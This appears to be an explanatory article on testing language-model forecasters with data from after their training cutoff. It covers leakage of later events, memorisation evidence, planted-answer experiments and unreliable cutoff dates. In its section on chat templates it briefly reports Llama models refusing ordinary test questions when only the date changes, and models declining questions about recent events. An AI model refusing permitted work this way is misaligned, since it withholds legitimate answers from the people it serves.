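# Testing large language models on data from after their training cutoff, and the cost of retraining them for each year

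## Testing a model on data from after its training period

Out-of-time testing means fitting a forecasting model to data from one period and scoring it on data from a later one. It is the standard check on a forecasting method because a model can fit past data closely and still fail to predict the future. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are hard to test this way. Their training text often runs to within a few months of their release, so it already describes nearly every past year one might want to test them on. The most direct remedy is to train a separate model for each year using only text that existed by then, which is expensive.

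*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao et al., 2025) lists weather, electricity, traffic, share prices and political events as things people now use language models to predict. Researchers who study forecasting want to know whether the models' probabilities are reliable, especially because some studies report that the models match or beat human forecasters. In finance, someone may invest money based on a prediction. A social scientist who has a model predict the effect of an old policy needs to know whether anyone could have made that prediction at the time. Researchers who measure AI capabilities have a similar worry about any test question older than the model.

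### The ordinary test by date

Gao and colleagues give a simple example in which someone fits a random forest to a company's share prices from 1960 to 2010, then tests its predictions on prices from 2010 to 2015. (A random forest grows many decision trees, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions.) Because the forest was fitted only to the earlier prices, any accuracy on the later ones must come from patterns that persisted. This no longer holds if the tester tries many settings and keeps whichever does best on 2010 to 2015, because the model then depends on the test data. To avoid this, testers usually choose settings using a validation sample, a slice of data between the training and test periods that is reserved for that purpose.

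A single boundary gives only one result, and 2010 to 2015 may have been unusual years for the market. So the tester moves the boundary forward a year at a time, fitting the model on 1960 to 2010 and scoring it on 2011, then refitting it with 2011 included and scoring it on 2012, and so on. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) describe three variants in the *Internet Appendix* to their study of stock returns. In a fixed scheme, the tester fits the model once and uses it for the whole test period. In a rolling scheme, the training window moves forward but stays the same length, while in a recursive scheme it grows to include all the earlier data. In their own study, they added a year of data at a time, refitted the whole model, and predicted the following year.

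Gu, Kelly and Xiu say the rolling and recursive schemes require a lot of computation, particularly for neural networks, but the amount is tiny by the standards of language models. Their random forests had 300 trees each, and the replication described in the University of Copenhagen blog post *Replicating Gu Kelly & Xiu (2020)*, which covers the core of the study, needed one virtual machine with 32 processor cores and 192 GB of memory. Each forest is trained from scratch, which takes so little computation that replacing it every year is an easy decision.

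To test a language model's forecasts, a tester might take a model that is already trained, show it prices up to 2010, and ask what came next. The 2010 cutoff limits only what the tester shows the model. Its training data may well include news stories, company reports and price tables from 2010 to 2015. A good score could therefore reflect memory, and as Gao and colleagues point out, a model that does well on this test may do badly on events after its actual training cutoff.

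### Where the training period comes from

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer uses a very large body of text to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) note in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that this text typically comes from a snapshot of the web at one moment, and that training generally ignores the documents' dates. Articles from 2009 and 2015 adjust the same parameters, and nothing keeps their effects separate. A tester can split a spreadsheet of share prices at any date because every row is dated, but can't split a trained model this way.

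In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model further on instructions, people's preferences between answers, or particular tasks, often with material newer than the pretraining text.

A model's training data supposedly contains no text from after its training cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives a cutoff of June 2026. The company's help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, lists cutoffs for older models, back to August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, and warns users that a model may lack accurate information about anything later. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), developers publish these dates to inform users and never meant them as a guarantee for testers. The reported cutoff, which is the developer's figure, can differ from the effective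 cutoff, which is the date indicated by tests of the model.

### Prospective tests and backtests

Every forecasting test has an as-of date, which is either the present or a past date, and the model must make its forecast using only what people could have known on that date. The type of test depends on whether the as-of date and the outcome fall before or after the model's training cutoff. For example, someone might test Claude Fable 5.1, which has a cutoff of June 2026, on 5 December 2026.

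In a prospective test, the tester asks the model about an event that has not happened yet, such as an election due in 2027, records the answer, and waits for the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, but the wait can last months or years, and by then the model may be out of date.

Alternatively, the tester might ask the model to predict, as of 1 July 2026, whether the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates by the end of September. The tester can check the prediction at once, because the outcome is already known, though it came after the model's cutoff. A backtest is a test like this, on past events but run as if from an earlier date. When the events fall after the cutoff, the model should not have seen them in training. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) uses this design for company takeovers. It tests language models on deals announced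 after 31 January 2025 and includes only models whose cutoffs precede that date. It also gives the models no news feeds or open web pages, because sites edit old pages and a search restricted by date can still return later facts. For Claude Fable 5.1 on 5 December 2026, such a backtest has about five months of events to draw on, compared with five years in the stock-price example.

To get more events, the tester has to use ones from before the cutoff, for example by asking the model to predict, as of 1 January 2024, who will win that year's US presidential election. But the training text almost certainly includes the result, and telling the model that it is January 2024 does not remove the result from its parameters.

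Temporal leakage is the use of information from after the as-of date, $t_0$. Finance papers call the resulting error lookahead bias. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain that events after $t_0$ both settle the outcome and shape what people write between $t_0$ and the training cutoff, $T$. A model trained on that text can learn the outcome even if the test question itself never appeared anywhere. A question is therefore open to leakage when its answer becomes known after $t_0$ but no later than $T$. *TEMPO* (2026) notes that ordinary test contamination is narrower, because it concerns a model reproducing training text word for word. Temporal leakage requires only general knowledge of the later period, so searching the training data for copies of the test questions would miss most of the problem.

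A model can know about recent events without leakage. For example, a model with a June 2026 cutoff may forecast a July vote better than a December vote simply because its training text included the June polls. Zhang and Stadie call this recency, meaning legitimate knowledge that makes a model better on events close to its cutoff even though it hasn't seen their outcomes. They treat a backtest score as a mixture of skill, recency and leakage. The tester wants to measure only skill. Recency and leakage both depend on where an event falls relative to the cutoff, so the tester cannot tell from the score alone which of the two produced it.

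### Scoring a forecast

For questions with a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $P$ and the outcome $Y$, where $Y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$(P - Y)^2$$

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Answering 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, which makes a convenient baseline. Testers average the score over many questions because one outcome is weak evidence of whether 0.7 was a sensible forecast.

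The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an event really has probability $q$ and the forecaster answers $p$. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when $p = q$, so a forecaster does best on average by giving an honest probability. A forecaster who does not know the outcome cannot average below $q(1-q)$, but a model that learned the outcome in training can. If the evidence available at the time supported 0.7 and the event happened, a model that answers 0.99 scores 0.0001 instead of 0.09, which looks like excellent forecasting in a table of results.

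### How performance falls with distance from the training period

Temporal generalisation is how well a model performs on data from after its training period. Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind measured it for language models in *Mind the Gap* (2021). At the time, researchers usually split a collection of text at random into training and test sets, so both covered the same years. *Mind the Gap* also noted that several of the tasks used to evaluate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, dated from 2014 to 2017, while the web text it was trained on covered 2016 to 2019.

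Their main experiment compared two versions of a Transformer-XL with 287 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They trained one version on text up to September 2017 and the other, the control, on the same amount of text but with documents from 2018 and 2019 included. They tested both versions on the same 24,000 documents, 1,000 from each month of 2018 and 2019, none of which were in the control's training data. The team repeated the comparison on two collections of news and one of scientific abstracts.

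The measure was perplexity. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so here too lower is better.

| Text | Share of control's training data from 2018–19 | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, trained to September 2017 | Increase |
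|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap also widened over the two test years. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the models month by month, because some months have longer documents that raise perplexity for any model. To see whether performance kept declining beyond two years, they trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, ending each training period six months earlier than the last, back to September 2012. Perplexity on text from 2018 and 2019 kept rising as the training period moved further back. A model 60 per cent larger did better overall, but its performance declined just as fast, and by late 2019 the smaller control model had overtaken it.

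Perplexity averages over every word, and most words do not depend on the date, so an increase of 6 or 16 per cent understates how much worse the model gets on words that do. On 287 words that had newly become common in the WMT news, such as "Novichok", the older model's perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 overall. Performance deteriorated fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. The effect also depends on the task. On questions about who held various government posts in 2019, accuracy fell substantially as the end of the training text moved further back. But when the question came with a passage containing the answer, a model trained to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on 2009 news as one trained to the end of 2009.

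The control model's advantage may come from both recent training text and leakage from later articles. For a test article from June 2018, its training text included articles from May, which a frequently updated model could fairly have used, and articles from July, which no real forecaster could have used. The experiment shows how much better a model appears under a random split than under a split by date, but it does not separate these two effects.

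A model's score on later data depends on how long after its cutoff the data were written. A model tested two years after its cutoff can look worse than an equally good one tested after two months. Training a new model for each year and testing it on the following year avoids this, because the gap is the same for every model. Dhingra and colleagues did something close to this with T5, a language model from Google. They adapted nine copies of it, each to news from a single year between 2010 and 2018. Each copy was less accurate on other years than on its own, and accuracy fell further for later years than for earlier ones. But all nine copies started from a model pretrained on web text from April 2019, so the copy for 2012 had already been trained on a good deal of text from after that year.

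A point-in-time model, one trained only on text available by a fixed date, would have to be retrained from scratch each time, as the random forest is. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained their models this way. Their experiments, including the search for good settings, took about 186,000 hours on TPUs, Google's specialised chips. Their largest model had 448 million parameters.

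## How later events get into a pretrained model and raise its scores

Training a separate model for each year is expensive, so it matters how much an ordinary model distorts a backtest on years its training text covers. The distortion depends on what the model learned about those years and how much its forecasts rely on that knowledge.

### From the event to the forecast

Temporal leakage comes from "bridge data", Zhang and Stadie's term for text written between the as-of date and the cutoff. In their example, a tester asks a model whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. If the as-of date is January 2023 and the cutoff is a year and a half later, the bridge data includes reports from 2023 of layoffs and interest-rate decisions, as well as the official growth figures. Pretraining on this data moves a forecast supposedly made in January 2023 towards what happened.

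To define the size of the effect, they imagine two models trained in exactly the same way, except that only one of them gets the bridge data. Both learn the same things from the earlier text, so any difference between their Brier scores comes from the bridge data. Nobody can run this comparison on a released commercial model, because there is no way to untrain it. But the definition does show what kind of text matters. Let $S$ be the amount by which an ideal forecaster would revise a forecast after reading the bridge data:

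$$S = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{earlier text and bridge data}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{earlier text}].$$

For an ideal forecaster, the bridge data lowers the average Brier score by the variance of $S$. Suppose the earlier text supports a probability of 0.4, which gives an expected score of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. If the bridge data contains the result, the forecast moves to 0 or 1 and the expected score falls to zero. If it contains only some months of economic news, it might move the forecast to 0.7 or 0.1 with equal chance. The expected score then falls to 0.15, an improvement of 0.09, which is the variance of a revision of plus or minus 0.3. So a model can improve substantially from later text that doesn't contain the answer. Text with no bearing on the outcome gives no such improvement, and any changes it causes in the forecasts are random, which makes the average score worse.

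*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, found that a model can make little use of a test question copied into its training data once the wording or format changes. The team trained models from scratch on web text into which they had inserted benchmark questions. Some came from WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test. Models that had seen a WinoGrande question in one format did worse on it in another format than on questions they had never seen. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, could not answer the originals.

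By contrast, a model trained on many paraphrases of a biography could supply the person's details in response to new prompts. Given only a name, the larger model did better after many paraphrases than after equally many exact copies. News about an event is more like the paraphrased biographies, since hundreds of articles state the same result in different words. A model can therefore probably use its memory of the result to answer a forecasting question it has never seen.

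Later events can also affect a model by influencing which texts it is trained on. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) describes a collection of old financial news that covers only companies that stayed in business. Small companies are more likely than large ones to shut down after a bad quarter, so the collection leaves out many of the small companies that did badly. A model trained on it would overestimate how well small companies do, even if every article predated the test period.

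### Recall of economic figures

The simplest way to find out whether a model remembers an outcome is to ask the model for it. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a reported cutoff of October 2023, only the name of an economic series and a date, and asked for the value. They covered January 1990 to September 2023, then repeated the questions for October 2023 to February 2025.

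| Figure requested | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after it | Answers after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 17 |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points | 17 |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points | 17 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points | 6 |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% | 292 |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% | 294 |

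An error of 0.26 points on unemployment is large for months in which the rate hardly moved. Asked whether the rate was above 4 per cent, GPT-4o was right 99 per cent of the time for dates before the cutoff and 53 per cent for dates after it. Nearly all its errors on the S&P 500 after the cutoff were underestimates, as one would expect if the model knew only the prices from before a long rise in the market.

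The samples from after the cutoff are small, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat them as descriptive. GPT-4o also got the direction of GDP growth right in every quarter after the cutoff, but there were only six. The evidence from before the cutoff doesn't depend on a comparison with these samples, because no forecaster could name the S&P 500's closing value to within 1 per cent on thousands of separate days from the date alone.

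GPT-4o's memory included news as well as numbers. When given a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right month and year 90 per cent of the time for dates before the cutoff and 21 per cent for dates after. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found traces of memory in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. Embeddings of sentences that named a statistic and a date, but not the value, helped to predict inflation and unemployment. So a researcher who only feeds the model's embeddings into another model can have the same problem.

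GPT-4o recalled recent and well-known numbers much more accurately. It gave the monthly change in US payrolls with no measurable error for the nine years before the cutoff, but its average error over the whole period since 1990 was 66 per cent. For individual share prices since 1990, the average error was 11 per cent among the largest fifth of companies and 25 per cent among the smallest. From 2014 onwards, these errors fell to 3 per cent and 15 per cent respectively. Backtests of trading in large American companies over the last ten years are therefore among the most exposed to this kind of recall.

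A failed recall test doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, because another prompt might bring it out. Lopez-Lira and colleagues illustrate this with Apple's share price, where GPT-4o's average error fell from 36 per cent without help to 6 per cent when the prompt included the previous two months' prices. This drop is weak evidence of hidden memory, since repeating last month's price will usually come fairly close. When they gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's two previous closing values, its average error was almost the same before the cutoff (0.50 per cent) as after (0.64 per cent). The direction of the daily change is more informative, because with the same help GPT-4o got it right 81 per cent of the time before the cutoff and 54 per cent after.

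### Covid in predictions from 2019

A model might recall a figure when asked for it directly and still not use it in a forecast. Sarkar and Vafa looked for signs of recalled information in the forecasts themselves. They took 1,000 earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave Llama-2 70B, a Meta model whose pretraining text ran to September 2022, the opening of each call, the company's name and the date. They instructed it to consider only information up to the call and to predict the company's risks in 2020.

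The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers, although nobody used it until February 2020. When Sarkar and Vafa removed the instruction to use only earlier information, the share rose to 12.2 per cent. For a call on 5 September 2019 from Zoom, the video-meeting company, the model listed risks that included the Covid pandemic and competition as more companies moved to remote work.

Remote work was a reasonable thing to mention in 2019, so it is hard to tell whether a mention of it came from knowledge of later events. To look for this less obvious kind of leakage, Sarkar and Vafa ran the same test on 1,000 calls from autumn 2018 and asked for risks in 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2 per cent of the answers for 2019 and 8.0 per cent of those for 2020. With "supply chain" added to the search, the shares were 19.7 and 26.6 per cent. The supply-chain result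 is weaker evidence, because American tariffs on Chinese goods gave companies another reason to worry about supplies in late 2019. The term "COVID-19" could only have come from later data, but counting the answers that use it gives only a minimum for leakage, since an answer can draw on knowledge of the pandemic without naming it.

If a model's knowledge of an event comes from its training text, it should depend on the training cutoff. In *DatedGPT*, Yan and Tang trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They gave each model the start of a sentence about the main concerns for the US economy in 2020. The model with a 2020 cutoff gave "Covid" a probability of 0.264 as the next word. Yan and Tang conclude that models trained only on text from before such an event do not leak it.

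Sarkar and Vafa's other test used elections to the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. They gave Llama-2 the biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races and asked who was more likely to win. Political scientists commonly treat very close races as unpredictable, yet in races with margins between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the model picked the winner 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The biographies came from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. A biography edited after the election might have revealed the result, so this test relies more than the Covid test does on its inputs being free of later information.

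Some tasks that don't look like forecasting have the same problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened later. It wouldn't change if the task were to extract names and dates from a 2007 earnings call, but it would if the task were to list the risks mentioned in the call, because what counts as a risk looks different after the 2008 financial crisis. A model trained only on text from before the crisis might classify a 2007 article about the housing market as optimistic, while a model also trained on text about the crisis might classify it as negative. The error comes from the model's training on later events, since the article itself contains no later information.

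Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, connected memory to accuracy more directly. They estimated how likely each prompt's text was to have appeared in the model's training data, and found that predictions of share returns from news headlines were better where this likelihood was higher. According to a conference *Discussion* (2026) of the paper, an increase of one standard deviation in the measure strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third, but the measure made no significant difference after the cutoff. Gao, Jiang and Yan model a contaminated forecast as the forecast the model would have made without memory, plus a fraction of the surprise that followed. Zhang and Stadie start from the same idea and derive its effect on a Brier score.

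### What a partial memory is worth

Let $P_{\text{hon}}$ be the forecast that the model would make from legitimate information alone, and let $w$ be the fraction by which memory pulls it towards the outcome $Y$. The forecast that the tester sees is

$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + w\,Y.$$

With $w = 0$ there is no leakage, and with $w = 1$ the model simply gives the outcome. Subtracting $Y$ from both sides leaves

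$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y),$$

so memory shrinks the error by a factor of $1-w$. The Brier score squares the error. If the honest score is $b_0 = (P_{\text{hon}} - Y)^2$, the observed score is $(1-w)^2 b_0$, and the improvement is

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.4 and the event happens, so that $b_0 = 0.36$:

| $w$ | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full gain |
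|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If a model's partial memory of an event moves its forecast halfway to the correct answer, the squared error falls by three quarters. The resulting forecast might be 0.7, which looks normal, so a tester looking for suspiciously certain answers would miss it.

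The other factor in the formula, $b_0$, limits how much memory can improve the score. If the honest forecast was 0.9 and the event happened, $b_0$ is 0.01, so even perfect memory improves the score by only 0.01. If the honest forecast was 0.2, perfect memory improves it by 0.64. A model that remembers the answers to a tenth of the test questions therefore improves its average score by 0.001 if those questions are like the 0.9 example, and by 0.064 if they are like the 0.2 example. This is why Zhang and Stadie object to reporting an average rate of contamination. Memory of surprising events is also a problem for anyone judging forecasters, because correct calls on such events are what make a forecaster look exceptional.

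The formula assumes that memory always moves a forecast towards the truth, but memory can also mislead, for instance when a model has read many confident articles predicting the wrong winner. The formula also requires the honest forecast, which nobody observes in a released model. Zhang and Stadie prove that a model's forecasts and the outcomes are not enough to determine how much of its score comes from leakage. The formula's $w$ combines whether the model absorbed a fact with whether it uses that fact when forecasting, and the recall tests on GPT-4o measure only what the model absorbed.

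### Experiments with planted answers

Researchers who add test answers to the training data know how much contamination a model received and can train a clean model for comparison. Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models in such pairs, with a standard model trained on ordinary web text and a second one on the same text with extra material inserted. They removed documents that matched the extra material from the web text, then assigned each item at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. The inserted material made up 0.016 per cent of the larger training set, which had 500 billion tokens.

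Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results for the largest pair, with 8 billion parameters, on four question-answering benchmarks. They took the difference in accuracy between the two models and subtracted the small difference on items neither model had seen.

| Copies of each test item | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.403 |

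Sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The gain from a single copy was too small to distinguish from zero. Differences in difficulty between the groups of items can't explain the rise, because the clean model's accuracy varied by at most 5 points across them.

Other Hubble results make it hard to apply these numbers to a commercial model. The same number of copies left a weaker memory when the training set was larger, and commercial models train on far more text than 500 billion tokens. But larger models needed fewer copies to memorise an item. When Wei and colleagues inserted material only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not remember it. The model remembered more when they inserted the material only during the last quarter than when they spread it throughout training. If this carries over to news, a developer who adds recent text late in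 training would strengthen the model's memory of recent events.

Hubble's items were exact copies of benchmark questions with no dates attached, so they can't be used to test what happens when a model reads news about an event and then has to forecast it. Zhang and Stadie built a second pair of models to test this. They started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and trained two copies further on about 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text mixed with invented news articles. The articles concerned real questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites that had resolved before April 2026. One copy was trained on articles that stated the outcome, and the other on the same articles at the same points in training, with the outcome removed. A separate model checked that a reader could answer the question from the first version but not from the second.

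They used 988 questions, excluding those the original model already answered confidently and correctly, and planted 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents for each. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no planted documents (a difference of −0.003). One document improved the Brier score by roughly 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and sixty-four by 0.063. For comparison, answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

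The copy that never saw the outcomes also improved, with a Brier score 0.036 better than the original model's on the topics the articles covered. Zhang and Stadie count this gain as recency, since the articles gave the copy background knowledge without the results. Legitimate knowledge and leakage therefore had effects of similar size in this experiment, and Zhang and Stadie could separate the two only because they had trained both copies.

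The gain from leakage was largest on hard questions, as the formula predicts. Zhang and Stadie sorted the questions into fifths by the size of the clean copy's error. With sixty-four documents, the gain rose from 0.010 in the easiest fifth to 0.128 in the hardest. They then estimated $w$ from how far the probabilities had moved and used the formula to predict the gain in each fifth. With sixteen documents, the prediction was within the margin of error in four of the five groups, and with sixty-four it was within the margin in three. It was too high for the hardest questions, where the model made much less use of the documents and $w$ fell to 0.16, compared with about 0.5 on the easier questions.

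"Hard" here means that the clean copy was badly wrong, which can be known only after the outcome. Sorting this way could also exaggerate the pattern, because the clean copy's error is part of the gain being measured. Zhang and Stadie therefore sorted the questions again by how uncertain human forecasters had been beforehand. With sixty-four documents, the gains were then 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the least to the most uncertain third, so they no longer rose. The results support the idea that leakage helps most with outcomes that surprised the model, but they don't show that it helps most with questions that looked difficult in advance.

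The planted answers also changed forecasts on unrelated questions. About 83 per cent of the planted outcomes were "no", and the contaminated copy gave probabilities nearly 0.10 lower on later questions that its training text did not cover. About 36 per cent of those later events happened, a larger share than among the planted questions, so the lower probabilities made its Brier score on them 0.028 worse. Leakage can therefore improve a model's scores on past events while making its forecasts of future events worse.

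The experiment used one base model and trained it further with LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original parameters fixed and adjusting a small set of added ones. The planted articles were more concentrated and more alike than real news coverage, which may have exaggerated the lean towards "no". The estimates of $w$ may not hold for a model that was pretrained on text about the same events, scattered among trillions of other tokens. Zhang and Stadie leave planting dated outcomes at that scale for future work. Comparing models trained from scratch with different cutoffs comes closer to real conditions, and *DatedGPT* (2026) reports that models trained on data covering the test years predict share returns better than models trained without it.

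## Why the published cutoff date does not mark a clean boundary

Many testers now try to prevent leakage by testing a model only on events after its training cutoff, but this may not be enough. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026, the latest reported cutoff among its eight models. It dates each paper by its earliest version, which ruled out 95 candidates that had already appeared as preprints. But the cutoff dates come from the models' developers and may be wrong for this kind of test. Later information can also reach a model through post-training, a search tool or the choice of questions.

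### Reported and effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective cutoffs of open models by testing them on old versions of the same Wikipedia pages. For the 5,000 most edited pages, they collected one version per month from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they averaged each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of the pages, leaving out the most extreme values. Perplexity is lowest on text that closely matches the training data, so they took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

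The method gave the right date for three models trained on the Pile, a public collection whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020. RedPajama was trained on data that included a copy from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on pages from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia text in it came from versions older than 2023. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A new crawl still picks up pages that copied Wikipedia years earlier, and the software that removes duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. The developers of FalconRW, another model, excluded wikipedia.org, but its perplexity was still lowest on pages from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles.

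A model may have trained on a good deal of text from after its effective cutoff, so a tester can't assume that the months between the effective and reported cutoffs are safe to test on. The month of lowest perplexity only shows which version of Wikipedia the model predicts best. RedPajama trained on pages from March 2023, so a tester who treated 2019 as its cutoff would be testing it on years that its training data covered.

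Cheng and colleagues needed each model's word probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the events happened. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and they used an algorithm to look for dates at which the average score changed abruptly.

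| Model | Developer's date | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | 96% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 32% |
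| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | 54% |

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with this pattern first trained on text up to early 2023 and then on a smaller selection of newer material. But in their results, eleven models from nine developers show a drop dated either 19 or 26 February 2023. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point than that nine companies stopped collecting most of their data in the same week or two.

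The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more worrying for a backtest because its score fell at the reported cutoff and again seven months later, which suggests that it could still answer some questions about the months in between. There is similar evidence for a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's public summary dates some of the model's data to no later than about May 2025, but *HindsightBench*, an audit of what models remember about dated events, puts the effective cutoff at July 2025, according to *Re-Search* (2026). Other models have no reported date to check. For example, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2.

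Asking the model for its cutoff is not a reliable alternative to the published date. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was September 2021, almost three years before its developer's date. Developers also train many models to decline questions about recent events, so a refusal does not show whether the model lacks the answer or has learned not to give it.

Paleka and colleagues tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a reported cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. The model may have learned this from text written after its reported cutoff. But in October newspapers were already discussing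 a November visit, and Paleka and colleagues say that the model could have guessed the date.

The newest studies measure the boundary as a period of declining accuracy. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, declines steadily and then levels off, and they report the months in which the decline starts and ends. For some models the end month moves by more than six months depending on which questions are included, so they repeat the estimate on 1,000 resampled sets of questions. Accuracy after the decline can still be above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a model may still know some later facts.

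Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the reported cutoff and the first test event. This would cover the two-month discrepancy for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but perhaps not the seven-month one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Testers cannot know in advance how long the gap should be, and each extra month removes a month of test data.

### Data newer than the pretraining text

A reported cutoff may describe only pretraining. Paleka and colleagues note that developers may collect user preferences later, and that these can carry a small amount of information about later events. *MADE* (2026), a test built on reports of faults in medical devices, gives the example of Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B-v1.5, which Nvidia built from Llama 3.3. Llama 3.3 has a reported cutoff of December 2023, but Nvidia's model used post-training data released in July 2025. A dataset's release date doesn't show how recent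 the events in it are, and a set of mathematics problems from July 2025 would reveal little about that year's news. But the base model's cutoff doesn't guarantee that the finished model has seen nothing later. Developers of point-in-time models therefore have to check both stages, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) does by applying its no-leakage condition separately to pretraining and instruction tuning.

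A system prompt can also supply later information without any training. Paleka and colleagues cite a leaked prompt from Anthropic's Claude app, for a model with a cutoff of November 2024, that reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had become president on 20 January 2025. A tester can leave this prompt out by running the model without the app, but some models come with a template that adds dates to every conversation. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes a template for Meta's Llama models that includes both a cutoff of December 2023 and today's date. Changing only the date made some Llama models refuse ordinary test questions. Where accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points, between 11 and 52 per cent of the answers contained a refusal or doubts about the date. A tester running a backtest therefore needs to check that the template's date matches the as-of date in the question.

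The release date is a safer boundary than the reported cutoff. Once a developer has released a model and stopped changing its parameters, later events can't affect them, whatever data went into pretraining or post-training. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model and confirm that it hasn't changed. With a closed model, the tester has to trust the developer to keep each version fixed. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, warns in *Backtesting with LLMs* that small updates to fix bugs or improve conversation could introduce later data, though it has never seen this in its tests. If developers began updating their models continuously, the release date would no longer be a safe boundary.

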